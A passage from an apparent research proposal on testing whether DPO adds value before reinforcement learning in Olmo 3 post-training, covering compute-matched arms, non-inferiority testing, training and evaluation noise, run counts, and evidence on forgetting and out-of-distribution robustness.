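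A similar control had a small effect in *DTP-OPSD* (2026), which uses GRPO together with self-distillation to train models to find the moment in a video that fits a description. The combined method scored 66.71 after 93.6 GPU-hours. Plain GRPO scored 65.95 after 58.4 GPU-hours, and training it for the same 93.6 raised its score to 66.09, which closed less than a fifth of the gap.

GPU-hours are the better basis for the main comparison because developers pay for them. But Ai2's software improvements more than halved the time for the same run, so a GPU-hour match that was fair one month could be far from fair the next. The lab should run every arm on the same hardware and software version, and also report the number of arithmetic operations.

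Giving every arm the same number of steps doesn't equalise compute either. In *From Imitation to Reward Discovery*, every path had 40 steps of preparation and 60 of GRPO. On-policy preparation took fewer GPU-hours than using GRPO throughout for a 4B agent (27.3 against 29.6) but more for a 1.7B agent (23.9 against 22.2). Answer length could cause a similar difference here, because DPO on Olmo's pairs tends to make answers longer, and longer answers increase the compute needed for every later step.

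The lab can match compute without a separate arm by extending the no-DPO run by 620 steps and recording its score at each of the three matching points. This works because Olmo's reinforcement learning uses a constant learning rate.

### Tuning, filtering and choosing checkpoints

Zhou and colleagues gave every arm the same settings, which can leave some arms better tuned than others. It is fairer to give each arm the same tuning budget, say 8,000 GPU-hours, and use it where it helps that arm most.

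For DPO, a sweep over four learning rates and three dataset sizes (50,000, 100,000 and 150,000 pairs) would take about 1,900 GPU-hours. Dataset size is worth including because Ai2 found that the best size depends on the task. In tests on its non-reasoning model, scores for chat and logic puzzles peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while competition maths scores were still improving. *Apertus 1.5* sweeps the learning rate, $\beta$ and batch size for ordinary DPO, length-normalised DPO and online DPO. The remaining 6,100 GPU-hours would be enough for about 820 steps of trial reinforcement learning. The arm without DPO could use its whole budget for reinforcement learning, in two trials of about 540 steps each.

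The SFT checkpoint that the arms share can also favour one of them. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025), lowering the SFT learning rate improved the SFT models moderately but made them much better after DPO, with the DPO settings unchanged. An SFT stage tuned to suit DPO would make DPO look more valuable, and a badly tuned one could hide its benefit. Ai2 chose Olmo's SFT checkpoint by its scores straight after SFT and some informal testing, which at least doesn't favour either arm on purpose. If the lab has money left over, the two main arms would be worth repeating from a checkpoint trained at another SFT learning rate.

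Filtering the prompts separately for each arm would take a lot of compute. Ai2's filter needs eight answers per prompt from the starting model, or about 839,000 answers for the 104,869 prompts in the final dataset. That is more than the whole 1,400-step run generated. Every arm can use Ai2's published prompts instead, since the SFT model did about as well on them as on prompts filtered for it.

Active sampling, a feature of Ai2's newer software, can then handle most of the remaining differences. It discards any group of answers that all got the same score, and keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full. Every arm then gets the same number of useful groups per step, but a weaker model may have to generate more answers to fill the batch. The compute used to generate the discarded answers should count toward that arm's total.

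The lab also has to choose which DPO checkpoint to use for reinforcement learning, and the one with the best benchmark scores may be the wrong choice. For its non-reasoning model, Ai2 compared DPO checkpoints trained with and without a limit on how much longer the chosen answer could be than the rejected one. The limit lowered scores after DPO but raised them after reinforcement learning. Ai2 guesses that, for the 7B model, shorter answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit in the reinforcement learning stage. Kang and colleagues found that the loss on held-out reasoning examples and pass@k at large values of $k$ predicted the final score better than benchmark scores did. They tested these predictors on SFT checkpoints, so they may not work as well for DPO, but pass@k is still a more sensible basis for the choice than the average benchmark score. The lab should use the same rule to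 choose checkpoints for the extra SFT and distillation arms.

In every arm, the lab should report the last checkpoint from reinforcement learning, whatever its score, just as *DTP-OPSD* reports the last checkpoint of its compute-matched run. It should also keep some benchmarks out of tuning entirely.

### How long to train

Olmo's comparison stopped at 1,000 steps, which may have been too early, because a starting point that looks worse at first can overtake a better one later. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a form of SFT that limits how far each update moves the model. Models trained this way started slowly in reinforcement learning, then overtook those with ordinary SFT. When Ai2 updated the settings for training its base model directly with reinforcement learning, the new version also improved more slowly at first but levelled off at a higher score.

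A planned length of 2,800 steps would be twice that of Ai2's released 7B model, and longer than the 2,300 steps after which the 32B model was still improving. Each arm would take about 20,700 GPU-hours. The lab should evaluate every arm every 100 steps and publish the full curves. It shouldn't stop an arm early because its scores are lower, since it might still catch up.

The final runs of all five arms, including the pairs and the extra 620 steps, take about 116,000 GPU-hours, and tuning takes another 40,000. At the $2 per GPU-hour that *Olmo 3* uses for its own estimates, the total cost is about $310,000 with one final run of each arm. For comparison, Ai2 used about 113,000 GPU-hours to extend its 32B run, with 224 GPUs for 21 days.

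### Other models' SFT data against the model's own

Lambert's mismatch hypothesis says that DPO mostly cleans up after SFT on text from other models. To test it, the lab needs a second factor, the source of the SFT data. It would train one copy of the Olmo 3 base model on answers from an outside model and another on answers of its own, then run reinforcement learning on each with and without DPO. If $Y$ is the final score, the hypothesis predicts

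$$\big[Y_{\text{outside}}^{\text{DPO+RL}}-Y_{\text{outside}}^{\text{RL}}\big]-\big[Y_{\text{own}}^{\text{DPO+RL}}-Y_{\text{own}}^{\text{RL}}\big]>0$$

All four runs get the same amount of reinforcement learning, so if DPO helps only after SFT on outside data, a difference in that amount can't be the reason.

A base model can't write good reasoning answers straight away, but Ai2 has published models trained from the same base with reinforcement learning and no SFT. The lab could use the version that covers maths, code, instructions and chat to answer the SFT prompts, then keep the answers that pass a check. The released reasoning model would be a worse source of answers because it learned to reason largely from Qwen and DeepSeek text.

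Even this wouldn't be purely the model's own writing, because Olmo's base model had already trained on reasoning by QwQ-32B and Gemini models, among others. The lab should therefore measure the mismatch instead of assuming it. A natural measure is how surprising the base model finds each dataset, per token:

$$m(D)=-\frac{1}{\sum_{(x,y)\in D}|y|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$$

If $m$ is about the same for both datasets, the experiment can't test the hypothesis.

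Answer quality is a bigger problem. QwQ-32B would write better answers than a 7B Olmo model, so the copy trained on its own answers would score lower after SFT and have more room to improve. DPO might then help that copy more for reasons unrelated to mismatch, as it may have done with Olmo's non-reasoning model. The outside answers should therefore come from a weaker model, perhaps a small Qwen3, chosen so that the two copies score about the same after SFT.

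The preference pairs cause a similar problem. Qwen models wrote both answers in each pair, so the pairs are less like what the copy trained on its own text would write. DPO could fail on that copy because the pairs suit it poorly, as some offline pairs did in Tang and colleagues' experiments, and the failure would look like evidence for Lambert's view. One more run would check this by using the copy's own answers as the chosen ones and a smaller Olmo model's answers as the rejected ones.

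With 300,000 SFT answers from each writer, the four main runs would take about 89,000 GPU-hours, bringing the whole experiment to about 245,000 GPU-hours, or $490,000. The actual cost would probably be higher. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that its published experiments took about 1,850 GPU-hours, but the whole project used 4,500, including preliminary and failed runs. At that ratio, this experiment would cost about $1 million.

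### What each result would mean

The lab should write down how it will interpret the results before it sees any scores. In this table, "ahead" means ahead by more than a margin fixed in advance, and a tie means a difference within that margin.

| Result | Most likely meaning | What a developer could drop |
|---|---|---|
| RL alone catches up within 620 extra steps | DPO is redundant | the whole stage |
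| RL alone catches up later than that | DPO saves compute but has no lasting benefit | the stage, if the RL run will be long anyway |
| DPO and extra SFT tie, both ahead of RL alone | more text from a stronger model helps, and contrast adds little | the rejected answers and DPO's loss |
| DPO and the preference reward tie, both ahead of RL alone | the pairs matter, but a reward can carry their information | DPO's loss, but not the pairs |
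| DPO and distillation tie, both ahead of RL alone | a stronger model's knowledge helps, by either route | DPO, if a suitable teacher is available |
| DPO finishes ahead of every other arm | DPO gets something from the pairs that the alternatives miss | nothing |
| DPO finishes behind RL alone | DPO leaves the model a worse starting point | the whole stage |

Several of the ties could occur together, and the natural choice would then be the cheapest of the tied methods. The answer may also differ by subject, as it did in Olmo's comparison, so the lab should fill in the table separately for tasks with checkers and tasks without.

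The runs with different SFT data need their own predictions:

| DPO's benefit after outside SFT data | DPO's benefit after the model's own SFT data | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| clear | none | supports the mismatch hypothesis; labs that write their own data can drop DPO |
| clear | about the same | mismatch isn't what makes DPO useful |
| none | none | long RL makes DPO redundant either way, so the hypothesis goes untested |
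| none | clear | contradicts the hypothesis |

Some results shouldn't count for or against dropping DPO. DPO improved Olmo before reinforcement learning, so a lab that sees no gain at that point has probably made a mistake or chosen bad settings, and should fix the stage before deciding whether DPO is needed. It should also fix a distillation arm that doesn't improve the student, or a reward model that doesn't reliably score chosen answers above rejected ones on held-out pairs, before counting those results.

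## How many runs would settle it, and by what test?

Four to seven full training runs of each of the two main recipes, with and without DPO before reinforcement learning, would probably be enough if repeated runs vary about as much as they do in comparable published experiments. The lab should test whether dropping DPO lowers the score by less than a margin chosen in advance, such as one point on the ten-benchmark average. Testing for any difference at all would be unreliable, because a small experiment can easily miss a real one.

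### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

Suppose a lab trains two models with DPO and two without. The models without DPO average 73.0 and 74.0 across the benchmarks, and those with DPO average 74.6 and 75.4. The mean difference is 1.5 points in favour of DPO, but with so few runs its 95% confidence interval goes from −1.3 to 4.3. An ordinary significance test finds no significant difference, so the lab might drop DPO despite estimating that it adds 1.5 points. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that a non-significant result can mean either that two methods are equivalent or that the experiment was too small. Smaller or noisier experiments are more likely to give a non-significant result, so using this test to justify dropping DPO gives a lab that wants to drop it an incentive to run a worse experiment.

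A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Let $\hat D$ be the measured average with DPO minus the measured average without it, and let $\delta$ be the margin. The test assumes that dropping DPO costs at least $\delta$, and gives up that assumption only if

$$\hat D + t\cdot\mathrm{SE}(\hat D) < \delta$$

Here SE is the standard error of the difference, and $t$ is set so that the lab has at most a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that DPO can be dropped. In the example, the left-hand side is 3.4 points, so the lab can't claim that the loss is under one point.

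*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) suggests a non-inferiority test for a model that is simpler or cheaper than the one it would replace. That applies here because dropping DPO removes a training stage. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) counts a method as more efficient only if it is non-inferior and measurably uses less of some resource. A recipe without DPO might fail the second condition if it needs longer reinforcement learning.

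The margin is one point because a developer could roughly make up a loss of that size by using the compute saved on DPO and its preference pairs for extra reinforcement learning, which would add about 1.1 points. A team that downloads Ai2's pairs saves much less compute, so it should set a smaller margin.

The lab should also publish the left-hand side of the inequality, the smallest margin its data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports its results in a similar way, so readers don't have to accept its definition of a negligible difference. If the interval for DPO's benefit ran from 0.1 to 0.7 points, DPO would be detectably better and still safe to drop.

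### Noise from evaluation

A model that samples its answers gets a slightly different score each time it takes a benchmark. The Olmo team measured this by evaluating 14 models three times each and averaging the standard deviations. *Olmo 3* gives figures for nine of the ten benchmarks in its comparison with and without DPO:

| Benchmark | Standard deviation (points) | Share of the average's variance |
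|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.48 | 48% |
| IFEval | 0.88 | 17% |
| ZebraLogic | 0.56 | 7% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.54 | 6% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.54 (assumed) | 6% |
| HumanEval+ | 0.46 | 5% |
| AGIEval | 0.43 | 4% |
| BigBench-Hard | 0.39 | 3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.29 | 2% |
| MMLU | 0.22 | 1% |

If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the noise in one model's average is

$$\frac{1}{10}\sqrt{\sum_b s_b^2}=\frac{\sqrt{4.56}}{10}\approx 0.21$$

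where $s_b$ is the standard deviation for benchmark $b$. The difference between two models' averages has $\sqrt2$ times as much noise, or about 0.30 points. Most of this comes from GPQA and IFEval. Running GPQA eight times, and everything else once, would cut the 0.30 to 0.23.

AIME 2025 has no published standard deviation, so the calculation uses the one for AIME 2024, a test of the same size. That value may be a little low. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points for fixed models on AIME 2024, with scores averaged over 32 attempts per problem, the number the Olmo team uses. Using 1.2 for both years would raise the 0.30 only to 0.37. Averaging over attempts matters far more than this choice. With one attempt per problem, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found standard deviations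 of 5 to 15 points on maths benchmarks, and one more correct answer on AIME adds about 3 points.

Olmo's 2.2-point gap after reinforcement learning is about seven times the evaluation noise, so lucky sampling on the benchmarks is very unlikely to explain it.

### Noise from training

Training is random too, because the order of the prompts and the answers the model samples both affect its updates. Two runs of the same recipe can therefore end up with different abilities, and evaluating one checkpoint repeatedly can't measure this variation. The Olmo team trained each version only once, so the variation can't be estimated from its data, and 0.30 is only a lower limit on the noise in the comparison.

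If $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is the standard deviation between training runs and $\sigma_{\text{eval}}$ the evaluation noise, the average of $n$ runs, each evaluated $m$ times, has variance

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_{\text{train}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}{m}\right)$$

Evaluating each model more times reduces only the evaluation noise. If a single run's score has a total standard deviation of 0.5, and evaluation noise alone has a standard deviation of 0.21, averaging three evaluations of each model would lower the total only to 0.47.

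Olmo's 2.2-point gap is less surprising if this total, $\sigma$, is larger. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, about one in 500 pairs of runs of the *same* recipe would differ by 2.2 points or more. The rate rises to about one in 38 if $\sigma$ is 0.7, and one in eight if it is 1.0.

Published confidence intervals often leave out variation between training runs. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) report a gain of 5.2 points on a software-engineering benchmark, with an interval of 3.3 to 7.1 that they calculated by resampling the benchmark's tasks. A second evaluation found the same gain, but it used the same trained model, so the gain from a second training run is unknown.

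Several papers from 2026 report repeated runs of reinforcement learning. *QLPO* is about shorter reasoning, and *Correctness vs Efficiency* is about code. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* and *PRIOR* cover models that handle images, while *MLToolBench* and *SD-Search* cover agents.

| Source | What the score covers | Runs | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
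| *QLPO* | five benchmarks | 3 | 0.5 at 7B, 0.7 at 3B |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | coding | 3 | up to about 0.5 at 32B, 0.7–1.0 at 7B |
| *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* | 14 benchmarks, 9B | 3 | 0.32–0.34 |
| *PRIOR* | the same training from two SFT checkpoints | 3 | 0.19 from one, 1.08 from the other |
| *MLToolBench* | machine-learning tasks, 35B | 3 | 0.6–1.0 |
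| *SD-Search* | larger question sets, 3B | 5 | 0.6–1.5 |
| *SD-Search* | a set of 125 questions, 3B | 5 | 2.2–2.8 |

For a 7B model and a ten-benchmark average, a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.7 looks like a reasonable planning range, but it is still partly a guess. An estimate from three runs is very imprecise. If three runs give 0.5, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a worse case, in which three runs of one recipe on a 35B model finished 7.7 points apart. One run fell far below the other two, and the spread was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe in the study. In small-GPU reinforcement learning, Verma measured a standard deviation of about 5 points, which would make a one-point margin impractical to detect.

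*PRIOR* has the design closest to this one, because it compares two starting points for the same reinforcement learning. Results also varied much less between runs from the better starting point. With three runs each, a difference in variation that large would turn up by chance about 6% of the time, so this is only weak evidence. But if DPO made reinforcement learning more predictable, that would help a developer who has the budget for only one final run.

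### The sample size

For a one-sided error rate of 5% and an 80% chance of passing the test when DPO truly makes no difference, each recipe needs

$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2(1.645+0.842)^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. The two numbers in brackets come from the normal distribution, one for the error rate and the other for the 80%. With $\delta=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$ the formula gives 3.1, and with $\sigma=0.7$ it gives 6.1. Rounding up to four and seven also roughly covers the cost of having to estimate $\sigma$ from the same few runs.

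| Standard deviation of one run | Runs per recipe if DPO makes no difference | Runs per recipe if DPO is worth half a point | Runs per cell to detect a one-point interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 25 | 13 |
| 1.0 | 13 | 50 | 25 |

The third column shows the case where DPO is really worth half a point. Dropping it is then acceptable by the lab's own standard, but the true effect is only half a point from the margin, and halving that distance quadruples the number of runs the test needs.

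At about 20,700 GPU-hours per run, four runs of each recipe would cost about $330,000 and seven of each would cost about $580,000. Verma points out that a lab can cut $\sigma$ instead of adding runs. In one case, 4-bit quantisation cut $\sigma$ to about a third of its value, which reduced the runs needed from 56 to about seven. But changing the training method like that could also change the answer about DPO, so the lab is better off with measures that don't change training, such as averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints.

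Using the same random seeds for both recipes, so that they see prompts in the same order, may not help much. In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning*, the standard deviation of the seed-by-seed difference between two methods was 0.61, larger than the 0.47 expected if the runs were unrelated. A paired test also has less information for estimating the noise. With three pairs and that standard deviation, the upper bound on the true difference would be just over one point even if the measured difference were zero.

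Each repeat should include a fresh DPO stage. If the lab trained one DPO checkpoint and repeated only the reinforcement learning, a checkpoint that happened to be good would raise every score in that arm, and the scores would be similar because the runs shared that checkpoint, not because DPO reliably helped.

### Why an interaction needs more

Comparing two recipes uses two noisy averages. Estimating an interaction uses four, so the estimate has twice the variance. The same precision therefore requires twice as many runs per cell and twice as many cells, or four times as many runs in total.

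Olmo's interaction estimate of −0.33 is imprecise because it comes from only one run per cell. If each trained model's score has a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% interval goes from about −2.1 to +1.4. That narrowly excludes complete redundancy, which would be −2.6, but reinforcement learning could still have removed most of DPO's benefit or none of it.

The lab could afford more runs of that comparison, because two of its four cells have no reinforcement learning. The test of Lambert's mismatch hypothesis is harder to afford, because all four of its cells include reinforcement learning. Detecting a one-point interaction there would take 28 full runs at $\sigma=0.5$, or about $1.2 million. The lab might reasonably settle for a rough estimate instead.

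### Whole curves and fitted ceilings

A score at the final step can't distinguish a head start from a lasting benefit. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how scores rise during training. They describe the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

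$R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steep the rise is. $A$ should be the same with and without DPO if DPO only saves compute, but higher with DPO if its benefit lasts.

A training run that is behind early on can finish ahead. When Khatri and colleagues let their model write longer answers, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645, but $C_{\text{mid}}$ also rose, from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300. By the formula, after 8,000 GPU-hours the model with shorter answers had made about 90% of its eventual gain, and the one with longer answers about 34%.

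Fitted ceilings are too imprecise to replace the main test, however. In three repeats of one recipe, the estimates of $A$ varied by up to 0.015 either way, and Khatri and colleagues suggest treating differences under 0.02, or two percentage points, as noise. That threshold is twice the margin here. Their curves are also fitted to scores on problems held out from the training set, which rise more smoothly than scores on outside benchmarks. With a score every 100 steps, a 2,800-step run gives 28 points to fit, compared with about 75 for their longest run.

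The choice of curve also matters. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of that run, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, but the actual curve was levelling off near 0.65. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a simple logarithmic curve, which has no ceiling, fits most runs about as well as the S-shape, because the plateau appears so late. Its extrapolations were reliable up to about twice the compute in maths, and less so in coding and planning. The lab could use fitted curves to judge whether the gap is closing and whether to train for longer, but a claim about the gap at ten times the compute would be mostly guesswork.

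### More than one model size

Khatri and colleagues also give a good reason to test models larger than 7B. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling of their basic recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. Once they had made their other improvements, removing the extra precision from an 8B model made little difference, but the extra precision helped again on a much larger mixture-of-experts model. DPO could likewise look redundant at 7B and still help a larger model.

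Repeating the full design at 32B would be very expensive. A cheaper plan is to do most of the runs at 7B, then one or two runs of each recipe at 32B to check that the results don't differ greatly. *QLPO* and *Correctness vs Efficiency* suggest that results may be more repeatable with larger models, but the 7.7-point spread at 35B shows that a lab can't count on it.

### Many benchmarks and a fixed plan

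The primary outcome should be the ten-benchmark average. If the lab also ran ten separate tests and dropped DPO if any one came out well, the chance of at least one false clearance could reach about 40%. The Holm correction keeps that chance to at most 5% by comparing the smallest p-value with 5% divided by ten, the next with 5% divided by nine, and so on. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied it across all 290 tests in *Probe with Participation Trophies* and kept planned tests separate from exploratory ones.

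To claim that dropping DPO is safe on *every* benchmark, all ten tests have to pass, so the claim needs no correction for multiple testing but does need far more runs. If each test had an independent 80% chance of passing, all ten would pass only 11% of the time. A workable compromise is to require non-inferiority on two averages, one for maths and programming and one for everything else, since DPO's effect moved in opposite directions on the two groups in Olmo's runs.

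The lab should publish these choices before training starts, along with the margin, the number of runs and the rule for discarding a run. The discard rule can decide the result, because leaving out one collapsed run in four might be enough to pass the test. The lab should therefore discard only runs that fail for reasons unrelated to the recipe, such as broken hardware. Plans do change, and *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) handles this sensibly by stating which rules were set before the tests and which were added later.

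### A cheaper staged design

The lab doesn't have to commit to every run at the start. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* advises repeating the baseline before any ablation, so the first stage could be three full runs of reinforcement learning alone. These would take about 62,000 GPU-hours, show whether $\sigma$ is nearer 0.5 or 5, and count towards the final sample. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes a substitute that needs even less compute, the variation among the last few checkpoints of a single run. This helps identify noisy benchmarks, but Verma rightly rejects it for choosing the number of runs, because a run's scores can be steady from step to step and still end up different from the next run's.

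Short runs are useful for finding bugs and unstable settings. Khatri and colleagues tested individual choices for up to 4,000 GPU-hours before moving to runs of 16,000 and eventually 100,000. But being behind in a short run isn't a reason to eliminate a recipe, because early scores can be poor predictors of later ones. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, two OLMo checkpoints both scored 3.5% on an arithmetic test, but after the same reinforcement learning their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%.

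The second stage would bring both main recipes up to four runs. The lab could then check the spread within each recipe, without looking at the gap between them, and add three more runs to each if the spread is nearer 0.7. If the lab also wants the option to test early and then continue, it should state this in the plan and split the 5% error rate between the two tests.

The extra SFT, preference-reward and distillation arms can run last, because if reinforcement learning alone passes the test, there is little left to explain. Skipping them would then save about 250,000 GPU-hours, at four runs per arm.

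## How could dropping DPO affect robustness out of distribution?

Dropping DPO probably wouldn't make a model lose more of its earlier abilities, because reinforcement learning preserves them well. The bigger risk is that the model gets worse at things no reward covers, such as refusing a disguised harmful request. Both conclusions are inferences from related experiments. The Olmo 3 team's comparison with and without DPO mostly used benchmarks from its own development suite, so it is weak evidence of how dropping DPO affects performance on unfamiliar inputs.

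### What counts as out of distribution

A recipe can cope well with one kind of unfamiliar input and badly with another:

| Kind of shift | Example | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts | the bakery problem in Spanish, or with the sentences in another order | the model can no longer solve it |
| New tasks | planning the bakery's delivery routes, after training on arithmetic | the model applies habits that don't fit |
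| Adversarial prompts | a harmful request hidden in a story about a baker | the model complies |
| Loss of earlier abilities | translating a recipe, after a long run on maths | the model is worse at it than before |

The last of these is usually called catastrophic forgetting. The inputs may be ordinary and missing only from the latest training stage.

Standard benchmarks can miss such failures. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model further on legal data. Its general-knowledge score rose by 0.4% and its instruction-following score by 0.7%, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%.

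### Lambert's conjecture

In Interconnects, Lambert guesses that Nemotron 3 Ultra will be "more robust out of distribution" and have fewer odd rough edges, because Nvidia used more on-policy methods to produce its SFT data. His reason concerns the source of that data, not DPO's loss. If a team keeps SFT data written by other models and only deletes the DPO stage, Lambert's view implies that the rough edges would stay, since he thinks DPO helps remove them.

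Timbers suspects that the contrast between a stronger and a weaker model could be a more robust signal than other preferences. That would favour DPO, at least in its delta-learning form. He compares it to a technique in image generation that guides the output using the difference between a well-trained model and a less trained one. Neither man cites a test of his guess.

### Why on-policy training forgets less

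The best evidence for the idea behind Lambert's conjecture comes from studies of forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They used SFT for some runs and GRPO for others, with dozens of settings, and compared each model's score on the new task with its scores on unrelated ones. The unrelated scores hardly moved as the model learned the new task with GRPO, but they fell with SFT, most sharply after training on maths. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so the penalty can't be what protected the earlier abilities.

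Similarly, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2024) reported that RLHF generalised better than SFT to new inputs, especially when they were very different from the training inputs, but made answers less varied. The study predates long reasoning runs and mainly compared RLHF with SFT, not DPO.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from how far a model had moved on the *new* task:

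$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is the set of new-task prompts, $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\pi$ is the model after it. A curve based on this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods in a small image-classification task, and 71% for the language models. They also worked out which labels would solve the image task while moving the model as little as possible from $\pi_0$, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So SFT can also preserve earlier abilities if its examples don't move the model far from $\pi_0$.

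Reinforcement learning tends to find nearby solutions because it can only reinforce what the model already does. Suppose a model solves the bakery problem by multiplication in 30% of attempts, by repeated addition in 10%, and gets it wrong in the other 60%. Keeping only its correct answers gives 75% multiplication and 25% addition, the same ratio as before. SFT on demonstrations that all use repeated addition would push that method to 100%. Both models are now always right, but the first has a KL divergence of 0.92 from the original and the second 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying conditions, policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the closest policy that is always right. (The proof and this example measure the divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above. On the image task, that version predicted forgetting almost as well.)

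Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a similar comparison on larger models. (This is not the team behind Thomson.) For SFT they used correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

| Training task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
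|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss means the other scores rose slightly. The other tasks included two safety tests, which makes the SFT losses more worrying. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, losing between 5.6 and 29.2 points with SFT and at most 0.2 with GRPO.

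The team then looked for the cause of the low forgetting. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama was trained on IFEval. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, an older method that doesn't compare answers with a group average, reduced the gains, but forgetting mostly stayed low. That leaves the fresh data as the main explanation.

However, the data has to be fairly fresh. Forgetting was still severe when the starting model wrote all the SFT answers before training began. When the model instead wrote new answers at the start of each epoch, there was little or no forgetting, and SFT did about as well on the target task as it had with the larger model's answers. This is a problem for a simple version of Lambert's conjecture, because a lab using SFT data that its own model wrote a month ago may not get the benefit of on-policy training.

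The losses in the table are also probably much larger than a full recipe would cause. Chen and colleagues trained on one narrow task at a time with a high learning rate. With a lower rate, the model forgot less but also learned less. Olmo 3's SFT stage covers many subjects, so the model is less likely to forget any one of them.

The two teams disagree about how reliable the KL measure is. Chen and colleagues report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments, so a lab should still test the abilities it cares about even when the KL divergence is small.

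### Does DPO forget like SFT?

DPO usually trains on offline data, so it might forget as much as SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues found some support for this when they trained on the chemistry questions with SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference model. They used the SFT answers as chosen and another model's wrong answers as rejected, and SimPO forgot about as much as SFT. Training on the model's own fresh correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, did about as well as GRPO. Contrasting chosen and rejected answers therefore gave no protection by itself, but this was a single task, and DPO's reference model could change the result.

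*CapTrack*, which the Thomson team cites among its evidence, suggests the opposite. Thede and colleagues, some of whom work for Thomson Reuters, trained seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on legal and medical data and measured the change from each original model on 28 benchmarks. In a comparison that used the same amount of data, subject mix, learning rate and batch size, SFT lowered scores by an average of 12.7%, while DPO lowered them by about 2.5%.

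Running DPO after SFT also reversed some of the damage. In the legal runs, the Llama models' instruction-following scores were 13.5% below those of the original models after SFT, but 1.7% below after DPO. A measure of how fully the models covered a question went from 14.1% below the originals to 4.8% above. This is the closest to direct evidence for Lambert's view that DPO smooths over the effects of SFT.

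This result may not carry over to Olmo. *CapTrack* used the original model as the reference for DPO, even when SFT came in between, whereas the usual reference is the SFT checkpoint. Measuring changes from the original model may have helped to restore its behaviour. The loss also included a small SFT term on the chosen answers. The models had already been through full post-training before the experiment, so they had a lot of behaviour from that training to lose and then recover.

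DPO also did harm, lowering multilingual scores by about 9% in some model families and the Llama models' refusal of unsafe requests by 7.1%. But Thomson's first DPO stage raised multilingual scores. The choice of preference pairs seems to matter at least as much as the loss function.

Thede and colleagues also tried GRPO on three of the original models, with a reward model for legal answers. The average loss was about 4%, similar to DPO's, but Llama got noticeably worse at following instructions and keeping to a required format. They didn't run GRPO after SFT, so their results don't show whether it would have repaired the damage that DPO repaired. If it would, a developer could drop DPO without losing that repair.

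### How well DPO's implied reward generalises

DPO also has a possible weakness in the reward implied by its log-ratios. If this reward ranks two unfamiliar answers in the wrong order, training has favoured the worse one. The reward's accuracy on new pairs is therefore one measure of how well DPO training generalises.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's implicit reward with a separate reward model trained on the same preferences. They used three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and six preference datasets, training on one dataset at a time and testing on the rest. The separate model won only 52% of the comparisons on familiar data but more than 90% on unfamiliar data. Still, the implicit reward's accuracy fell only modestly, by 3% on average and at most 7% across five settings.

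Later work gives a more complicated picture. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds of reward on six models. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each ranked correctly, where guessing would score 50%:

| Training pairs | Test pairs | Separate reward model | DPO's implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | familiar chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
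| Chat | chat, with answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
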